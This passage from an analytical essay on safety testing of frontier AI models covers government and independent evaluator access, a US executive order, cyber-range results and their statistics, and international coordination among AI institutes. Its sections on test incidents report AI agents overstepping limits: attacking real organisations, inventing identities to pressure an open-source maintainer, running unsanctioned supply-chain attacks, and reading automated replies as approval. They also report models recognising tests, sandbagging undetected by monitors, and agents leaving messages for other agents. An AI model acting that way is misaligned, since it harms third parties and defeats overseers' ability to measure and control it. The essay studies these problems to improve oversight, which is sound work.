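The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, described the terms. The British evaluators looked for signs of misalignment, such as the model trying to preserve itself, and for signs that it could tell it was being tested. They changed one part of the test environment at a time to see which parts affected its behaviour. Evaluators could publish their findings independently, but only after the company had reviewed the text and possibly removed parts of it. Anthropic also published its own summary of the main findings.

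A week of testing seems fairly normal. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the periods that companies and testers have disclosed. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week in February 2025, and had two weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, had eight days with two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. These testers are private, so the figures don't show what governments usually get, but the British institute's week with Sonnet 4.5 is in the same range.

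In a week, evaluators can run tests they prepared in advance, but they have little time to follow up a strange result, and the developer has even less time to fix what they find. An earlier checkpoint allows more time but may differ from the finished model, so the best arrangement is to supply both. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported doing this for its o3 model, giving outside assessors early checkpoints and then the final launch candidates. It named the American and British institutes among the bodies it had worked with.

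### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a second route for government testing in the United States. The third section of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) describes the process. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had postponed a signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken the country's technological edge, Matt O'Brien reported for the Associated Press.

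1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, decides how capable a model must be at cyber operations to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the agency makes the decision after consulting other officials, and the benchmarks are secret.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that standard.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
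4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order's 30-day period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports mostly described it as a month before public release. These partners would normally receive the model before the public, so the government could have it for considerably longer than a month before ordinary users get it. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered the government only two days would still be acting within the order.

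It is narrower than the centre's agreements, which cover national security risks in general. A model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model.

The order also changed who is in charge. In May, NIST had presented its centre as the industry's main contact in government for testing. The following month, Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, to design the new process. They must consult several bodies, including NIST. The order does not cancel the centre's own agreements, so a developer may now have to deal with two groups of government testers. The two groups do work together on some things. The centre wrote its guide to AI incidents with the NSA and CISA, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response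 Practices*.

Under the order, the testing provisions cannot be read as authority to require a licence or permit to release a model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nevertheless thought the process was voluntary mainly in form, because the government was building secret benchmarks and a managed period of review before release. Companies also have reason to wonder what would happen if they refused testing, because other parts of the government can make a release difficult even if the evaluator cannot delay it. In spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend its preview of Mythos to another 70 organisations, and in June the Commerce Department temporarily put export controls on the model. Neither step depended on a testing agreement.

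### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and the White House announced in early August that they had met the deadline. It did not publish the framework, which is not classified, although its benchmarks and thresholds are, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had commented on a draft.

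White House staff went through the finished evaluation framework with companies on 4 August. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them. Fortune (2026) reported two days later that those present had agreed to the arrangement. Uninvited companies and America's allies had to guess at what the framework contained.

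Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either. During the 30-day review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit the number of staff who can use it and log who does. Various officials would conduct the review, and no single office would be responsible for it. At the meeting, officials encouraged companies to hand over versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release.

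Testing a nearly finished model shows most accurately what the public will get, but by then the company has probably set a launch date and has little time to make changes.

Leaving out open-weight models is also questionable, because testing before release matters at least as much for them as for closed models. The reported framework expressly does not restrict open-weight models after their release. Evaluators need no permission to test such a model once it is released, but without early access they get it only when everyone else does. If they then find something dangerous, the developer can't recall the copies.

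The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and there was no sign by early December that it had done so. Some secrecy is reasonable. A published cyber benchmark would help developers train for the test, and an adversary could use a detailed threshold to work out which models are worth stealing. But neither reason explains why the public can't know how long a review lasts or what a developer has to hand over.

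In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, the Federation of American Scientists objected in October that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The federation suggested that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. It also wanted NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order gives none.

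It is unclear whether foreign governments can become trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply when Axios asked them for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). This uncertainty is a serious weakness if the framework is meant to be part of an international regime. The framework may well contain specific rules of the kind Keohane looked for, but a government that has never read them can't complain that an American developer ignored one.

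### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised much deeper access, but to private evaluators rather than governments. Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators and give them access like that of its employees. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised his company would do the same.

An incident that July had shown why short visits were inadequate. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit then investigated at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days over three visits, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' work was often wrong,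 overconfident or hard to understand.

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. It said it wanted to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

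The main disagreement had been over control of publication. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible. Under the final terms, it can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

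No other evaluator has terms as good as METR's. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic may give it more access later. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture.

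OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company chose four assessors, each with different tasks and terms.

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes what they are looking for. They want to know whether training gives models a reason to undermine human control, whether the models try to do so in tests or in the company's internal use, and whether anyone would notice.
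- Transluce, an AI research lab, has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR is conducting two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that they focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.
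- Goodfire, which develops tools for studying the inside of a model, is helping to monitor and debug training. ITPro noted that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Mother Jones thought these terms were not what Altman had promised, noting that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the research teams and choose which staff they speak to. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. The parent company of Mother Jones has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to check the magazine's account, but Apollo confirmed in its own announcement that its team works under "scoped rules of access".

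In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors and saw value in their work, but concluded that the terms fell short of employee-level access. He also noted that OpenAI's announcement tied the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed on 29 September, and did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge.

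The best part of Apollo's terms may be its right to describe what it was not allowed to see. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if it confirms the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The American centre's agreements may contain a similar right, but the public has not seen the centre use it.

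| Arrangement | What the evaluators get | When | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's five company agreements | Models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Before and after release; number of days unknown | Unknown |
| UK AISI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | An early snapshot | From seven days before launch | The institute, after company review and possible redaction |
| August 2026 US framework, according to press reports | Closed models, preferably near their final form | For up to 30 days before release | Unknown |
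| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | From October 2026 | METR, with narrow redactions that it can dispute |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints and training data | For four months from November 2026 | Apollo, with redactions whose effect it can explain |

None of these arrangements is known to give the evaluator a power to delay a release.

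On 3 December the companies that had signed the Accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These auditors will also be private, and governments will presumably read the same redacted reports as everyone else unless they make their own arrangements. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in an Associated Press report what role is left for government testing if the largest companies choose and host their own evaluators. One answer is that a government can test a model against classified knowledge of real attackers, which a nonprofit may not have. Another is that a company can replace METR but not a government, which answers to voters.

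### Will the access last?

Companies get something in return for access. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help confirm its safety claims, guard against blind spots and build trust. This is a favourable account of its own policy, but OpenAI has also asked American policymakers to give the government's centre more money and support, which it would have little reason to do if it wanted to be rid of the tests.

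Testing may also protect companies from stricter rules. On 4 May 2026, the day before the centre announced its three new agreements, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported a plan to require the Pentagon to test AI models that federal, state and local governments use. A rule like that would make voluntary testing look attractive, though the plan didn't cause these agreements, since the companies had surely been negotiating for longer than a day.

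Competition for a good reputation can also help. Altman matched Anthropic's pledge even though no law required either pledge. If both companies host evaluators in their offices, the first to stop will have to explain why.

But each of these gains can disappear. A company that cooperates to avoid regulation needs to believe that regulation is possible, and the White House has given it less and less reason to. The June order disclaims any power to license models, and Trump has described the Accord as self-policing. The law firm Crowell & Moring saw the Accord as a move away from the government scrutiny that the June order had begun (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). More of the pressure now comes from outside the White House. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. A state lawsuit might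 persuade a company to be more careful, but it might also make the company's lawyers reluctant to let outsiders collect evidence of problems.

Companies also have less reason to cooperate for the sake of goodwill. As long as the centre publishes nothing about its tests of unreleased American models, a company gets little public credit for cooperating and would risk little blame for stopping. It can get more credit by working with METR or Apollo, which publish reports. Meanwhile, government testing is becoming more burdensome. A month is a long wait when competitors are releasing new models, and a developer has to trust several agencies to keep a copy of its most valuable product safe.

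Some form of government access will probably last, because it places little burden on the companies and a public withdrawal would be embarrassing. The quality of that access is less likely to last. A company that has grown tired of testing could keep its agreement but hand over a model five days before launch instead of three weeks, or leave the safeguards on and withhold the chain of thought. Other governments would have no way of knowing, because they can't see the contracts, the framework or most of the results.

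## What government tests can establish

A government that could read every test report would still have to decide how much to believe. The American centre publishes nothing about its tests of unreleased American models, so the best public evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In 2026 AISI described its cyber evaluations in enough detail for outsiders to see what it found and some of what went wrong.

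### From a score to a judgment of risk

A score is not yet a measure of danger. Evaluators get from one to the other in six steps, and each can fail.

1. They choose a threat, such as a criminal who uses a model to take over a company's network. They can only choose threats they have thought of, and AISI says that finding kinds of misbehaviour no earlier model has shown is still an unsolved problem.
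2. They build tasks that stand for the threat. AISI began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that these were too simple and unrealistic, and said little about how a model would fare against defenders. The institute therefore moved to cyber ranges, which are mock networks of many machines.
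3. They try to draw out the model's full ability, which they call elicitation. They switch off safeguards, supply software tools and give the model plenty of time. If they allow too little computing, they measure their own budget. AISI found that raising the limit changed both the capability it measured and how fast the frontier appeared to move.
4. They score the result. A model may reach the goal by a shortcut the designers never intended, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.
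5. They compare the score with a threshold. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the "Critical" cyber level covers a model that can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Someone still has to decide how many systems count as many.
6. They infer what would happen in the real world. That depends on who can get the model, how alert the defenders are, and what attackers could already do without it.

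Two governments could agree on every step up to a model's test score and still disagree about how dangerous the model is, because the last two steps of the assessment involve policy as well as science.

### Two simulated networks

One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, that the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts in May.

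AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access. The test range had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say how it would do against a well-defended company.

The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route to the target. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had done so. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and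 GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

This result is impressive, but the test conditions limit what it shows. AISI had meant the models to break into the network's outward-facing machines first, but a router error let them reach protected internal systems directly. The range had automated protection but nobody watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the range also had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines.

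Some of these conditions made the task easier than a real attack, but others may have made it harder, since a network without neglected old machines offers an attacker fewer openings. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. AISI regards the scores as a minimum, because a bigger budget or a human helper might have improved them.

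Agreement between evaluators who use different tasks reduces some of these doubts. Irregular, a private testing company, tested GPT-6 Astra on real security problems in current software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on the easiest group of problems rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for Astra, an increase that a router error in a British simulation can't explain.

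### How much ten attempts can show

Ten attempts is a small number. Suppose that a model has a fixed chance p of finishing a range, and that the attempts don't affect one another. The probability of exactly k successes in n attempts is

[n! / (k!(n−k)!)] p^k (1−p)^(n−k).

The April result of 3 successes in 10 attempts is compatible with a model that finishes one attempt in fifteen and with one that finishes almost two in three. These rates are the ends of a 95% interval. At a success rate of about 6.7%, the probability of 3 or more successes would be only 2.5%. At about 65.2%, the probability of 3 or fewer would be 2.5%.

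| Model | Range | Successful runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The rise from 3 to 6 within about a month is weak evidence that Mythos Preview improved. If the two versions were equally good and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, a gap at least that wide would still appear about 37% of the time. Better evidence of progress is that the newer version also finished AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which the April version could not. Finishing one attempt fewer is also too little evidence to rank GPT-5.5 below the April version.

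More attempts would narrow the interval considerably. With 30 successes in 100, it runs from 21% to 40%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, 100 runs would cost about $17,000. An institute with £66 million a year can afford that, but it might not be able to fit the runs into a week of access.

The calculation accounts only for chance, and even a hundred attempts on one simulated network would not show how a model performs on others. Scores also change with the set of tasks. In April, AISI reported a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview on expert-level challenges. When AISI later compared it with GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A foreign official who compared Mythos Preview's April score with GPT-5.5's later score would wrongly rank Mythos Preview higher.

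### Why a pass proves less than a failure

In a test for dangerous abilities, one genuine success is enough to show that a model has the ability. A model that never succeeds may lack the ability, but it may also have had too little time, the wrong tools or bad luck. A model with a 10% chance of finishing a range on each attempt would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, and a criminal with the same model could keep trying.

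Cooling Tower, for example, simulates an attack on the computers that control industrial machinery. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems that lead to those computers, so AISI noted that the result didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. In May, a newer version completed the simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A government that had taken the April result as reassurance about power stations would have had to reverse that judgment a month later.

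Tests of safeguards have the same asymmetry. Evaluators can show that a safeguard has a hole by finding a request that gets past it, but if they find none, someone with more patience still might. OpenAI added a similar caution to its system card six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, stating that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

A test can also exaggerate a model's ability if the model cheated or the evaluators accidentally left an easy way in. Evaluators can check for this by reading the record of a successful attack, but they can't learn from the record of a failed attempt what a better one would have achieved.

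### Agents that acted outside the test

In July 2026 AISI lost control of a test comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. It had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

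In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

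Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) went out of bounds, compared with 1 of the 35 Sol runs (3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would do so elsewhere. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The runs therefore affected one another, but the interval calculation above assumes they were independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, although agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too.

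AISI and OpenAI describe the instructions a little differently, though their accounts can both be true. OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. AISI says it had not specifically told the agents to avoid using the internet in this way or to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't been clear that well-trained models needed to be told. AISI doesn't know to what extent the agent understood that its targets were real.

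Other testers had similar problems that summer. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face earlier in July. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems after someone left a third-party test environment connected to the internet. A second outside tester reported further cases on the same day as AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

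In these cases, evaluators have a duty to people who never agreed to take part in a test. AISI met part of this duty well by stopping every run within about an hour of the alarm on 28 July, warning GitHub, which hosted the project, and announcing plans for an independent review by METR. But the misbehaviour had begun on 25 July. Nobody had built a system to monitor the evaluation as it ran, and general security monitoring caught the problem instead. AISI admitted it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It has since promised live monitoring and tighter network controls, and it ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

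The duty also crosses borders. A British agency was testing American models, and one of them attacked a project on an American company's platform. A regime would have to settle who warns whom in such a case and who pays for any damage. It could also require evaluators to block internet access by default and to watch dangerous runs live. These would be the kind of specific, consequential rules Keohane looked for.

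### Models that recognise a test

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, AISI tested whether the model would repeat the summer's misbehaviour. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the test, which this time used other language models to simulate the whole environment so that no action could reach a real system. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people then install. With its cyber classifiers off, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did.

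Those figures come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra was more dangerous than the two older models by number of completed attacks, but only Astra asked for permission, which complicates the scoring. It often asked before it attacked, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated outside target.

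AISI thought this test's main weakness was that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. Models can be good at noticing such signs. In an experiment AISI reported in April, an open-source agent in a sealed test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators, despite precautions.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that a model recognises 80% of tests. (The numbers are invented.) It misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognises and in 20% of those it mistakes for real work. Evaluators would measure

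0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%,

while the rate in real use would be 20%. The error could also run the other way. A model that believes it is in a simulation may attack freely because it thinks nobody can get hurt, and in that case 29.2% would be too high. More runs wouldn't help, since they would only measure the wrong rate more precisely.

A related problem is that a model might deliberately underperform on capability tests. OpenAI reported that, when testers instructed it to, Astra could do this without its monitors noticing. This makes a low score harder to trust, though it doesn't show that the model would underperform unprompted.

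OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, while AISI found the opposite. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that OpenAI looked at a wide range of ordinary work, while AISI looked at hacking exercises modelled on known incidents, with the filters off. A third government that saw only one of these results would misjudge the model.

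### Use inside the developer

A test a week before launch comes too late for some risks. By then, a developer's staff may already have used the model to write code or run experiments, perhaps with fewer restrictions than customers face. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI evaluation. AISI concluded from that summer's incidents that harm may come from agents working in research settings as well as from people misusing released products.

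OpenAI accepts this in its own safety framework, which requires safeguards on Astra even for internal use. These include encrypting copies of the model, monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a task, and a behaviour test the model must pass before employees can use it. A government evaluator can't check any of these safeguards by sending prompts to a finished model. It would need access before internal use begins, or permission to test the company's controls as well as the model. AISI has started testing such controls, with a team that tries to defeat developers' internal monitoring.

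### Whether testing is ready for international rules

There is a good case that testing is too immature to support international rules. The institute with perhaps the best public record expected the Zero Energy test to outlast 2026 and was wrong. In November 2025 it estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that pace too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A treaty that named a particular test might be out of date before governments ratified it. A developer that passed could then present an obsolete result as official approval.

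The opposing view is that measurement matures because people agree on rules for it. Several of the problems above could be solved without a scientific discovery. Evaluators could agree on how many runs to make, how much computing to allow and which safeguards to remove, or at least report what they chose. If a second government had repeated Zero Energy, it might have found the router error. Britain and the United States already do some joint work, such as an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the International Network has begun to set out agreed practices.

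The second view is stronger on how evaluators run and report tests. Requirements to publish the number of attempts, the computing limit and any known faults would be useful now and would remain so after today's tests become obsolete. The first view is stronger on what should follow from a good result, because no current test can support a rule that a model which passes is safe to release.

International rules could reflect this difference. A confirmed dangerous result could oblige a government to warn others, while a pass would give the developer no benefit. This would require much less confidence in the tests than mutual recognition, under which one authority accepts another's results instead of repeating the work. But it would give developers a reason to make testing difficult, because the results could only hurt them. As long as access is voluntary, that may be a bigger obstacle than the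 statistics.

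## Whether governments coordinate their testing

Governments could introduce a duty to warn one another about dangerous results more easily if their evaluators already compared findings. Some do. Ten jurisdictions belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network, for short), and the British and American evaluators have tested several models together. But "coordination" can mean anything from reading each other's reports to acting together in an emergency. It comes in at least five degrees:

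1. In parallel testing, each government tests whatever models it can get, in its own way.
2. With shared methods, governments agree on how to design, run or report tests, though each still decides what to test.
3. In a joint test, two or more governments examine the same model and compare what they find.
4. With shared results, a government passes on findings about a model that the others haven't tested, even if they embarrass one of its own companies.
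5. With agreed responses, governments settle beforehand what each will do after a certain result. They might promise to warn one another within two days, or to ask the developer to delay the release.

Parallel testing isn't cooperation in Keohane's sense, because no government adjusts its behavior. Each of the other four generally requires more of a government than the last, but governments needn't take them in order. Close allies may exchange secret findings without agreeing on a method, and governments that would never exchange secrets can still agree on how to count successful attacks. Shared methods are usually the easiest to achieve. Agreed responses are the hardest, and they would include most of the injunctions Keohane looked for.

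### The Network

The Network held its founding meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when the members renamed it. The American centre hosted them in San Diego that month. Britain is the coordinator for 2026, which seems to involve organising meetings and leading work on documents. The role gives Britain no evident power over the other members.

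The two leading members describe the Network's purpose differently. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits the agency's own centre with founding the Network. NIST wants the centre's participation to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and it promises that the centre will keep advocating for American interests there. The British institute writes more about trust and common ways of understanding AI. Keohane pointed out that members of a regime don't need identical motives, but a government that joins mainly to spread its own practices may be more willing to write guidance than to follow someone else's.

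### What the members have agreed

Members used the San Diego meeting, held alongside the research conference NeurIPS, to discuss methods with companies and researchers. They published the outcome in February 2026. AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight areas of consensus. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before they design it;
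- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its ordinary performance, and set up the test accordingly;
- check for faults, for example by reading the records of test runs;
- report each evaluation separately;
- write headline findings that non-specialists can follow;
- estimate how uncertain the results are;
- consider other languages and cultures, where safeguards may work differently.

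This is sound advice that evaluators don't always follow. But a competent evaluator would probably accept all eight points even if there were no network, so the agreement is shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues.

Members left five questions open. One was whether a test needs a risk model, an account of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm. Without one, two governments could get the same score and have no common basis for deciding whether it should worry them. The other four were what to test first when money and staff are short, which details to keep secret, how flexible a standard report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it.

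In July 2026 the members met again in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had promised it for that month back in April, as Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported. AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes three papers in which individual institutes took up the open questions:

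- Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems. It recommended realistic test environments and measures of how a system reaches a result as well as of the result itself.
- Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and methods. It would withhold sensitive material such as data on biological and cyber threats, and details of how testers got past safeguards.
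- France's institute advised evaluators with few resources to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. They could then start with light tests and go deeper only where they found something.

The Canadian paper comes closest to addressing a problem that an international regime would have to solve. A government can't act on another's warning without some detail, but that detail may be what an attacker needs. The paper is about what evaluators should publish, though, and governments could share more with each other in private.

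### What the guidance leaves out

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers only automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers, and assumes that the evaluator is using a test someone else has built. It advises evaluators to use the same scoring criteria for every model, but lets them vary the prompts when they want to know the most a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. It also advises them to record any change they make to the method, the reason for it and its effect on the results, and to compare automated grades with human judgments on a sample of answers.

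The members left out tests of safeguards, agents, and how a model is inclined to behave, as well as studies of how much a model helps a person compared with an internet search, and the interpretation of results. So the guidance doesn't cover the British tests that caused the most concern in 2026. Zero Energy tests agents, and the simulated supply-chain attacks tested what GPT-6 Astra was inclined to do. The members refer readers to other publications on agents and plan to take up the topic next.

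Neither the February list nor the July document requires anything of a government. No member has to test a model, tell the others about a result or accept their findings. The July document gives advice to third-party evaluators, which are independent of the developer and many of which are private. A footnote mentions a requirement that evaluations show their validity and be reproducible, but it comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

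Governments' approaches still show some sign of converging. The members based their document largely on a NIST draft, from which they took three principles for designing a test: comparability, realism and cost control. Starting from one member's draft is a normal way to solve a coordination problem, since it gives everyone something to agree on. It also served the American aim of spreading its own practice, which Strange would have called the strategic purpose of an international organisation.

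Common software may matter more than common guidance. Britain's institute distributes Inspect, a free framework for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, including some in the United States. Two institutes that run the same code with the same settings can compare their results without negotiating each detail of the test. But sharing software doesn't commit them to anything, and either could switch at any time.

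### The Network's joint exercises

The Network has tested models jointly as well as producing documents. For the first exercise, in autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They looked at its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it made up information that wasn't in a text they had supplied. The main lesson was that small differences in how the institutes ran a test could noticeably change the score.

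Singapore led a second exercise in early 2025, on how well safeguards work across languages. The institutes tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the automated graders made enough mistakes that people had to check their results. The institutes reported a third exercise, on agents, in July 2025. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the part on cybersecurity.

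Simple arithmetic shows why the institutes spent so much effort on method. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of solving each task in a set, and that its attempts don't affect one another. An institute that allows one attempt per task will report a score of about 10%. If another allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds, it will report about

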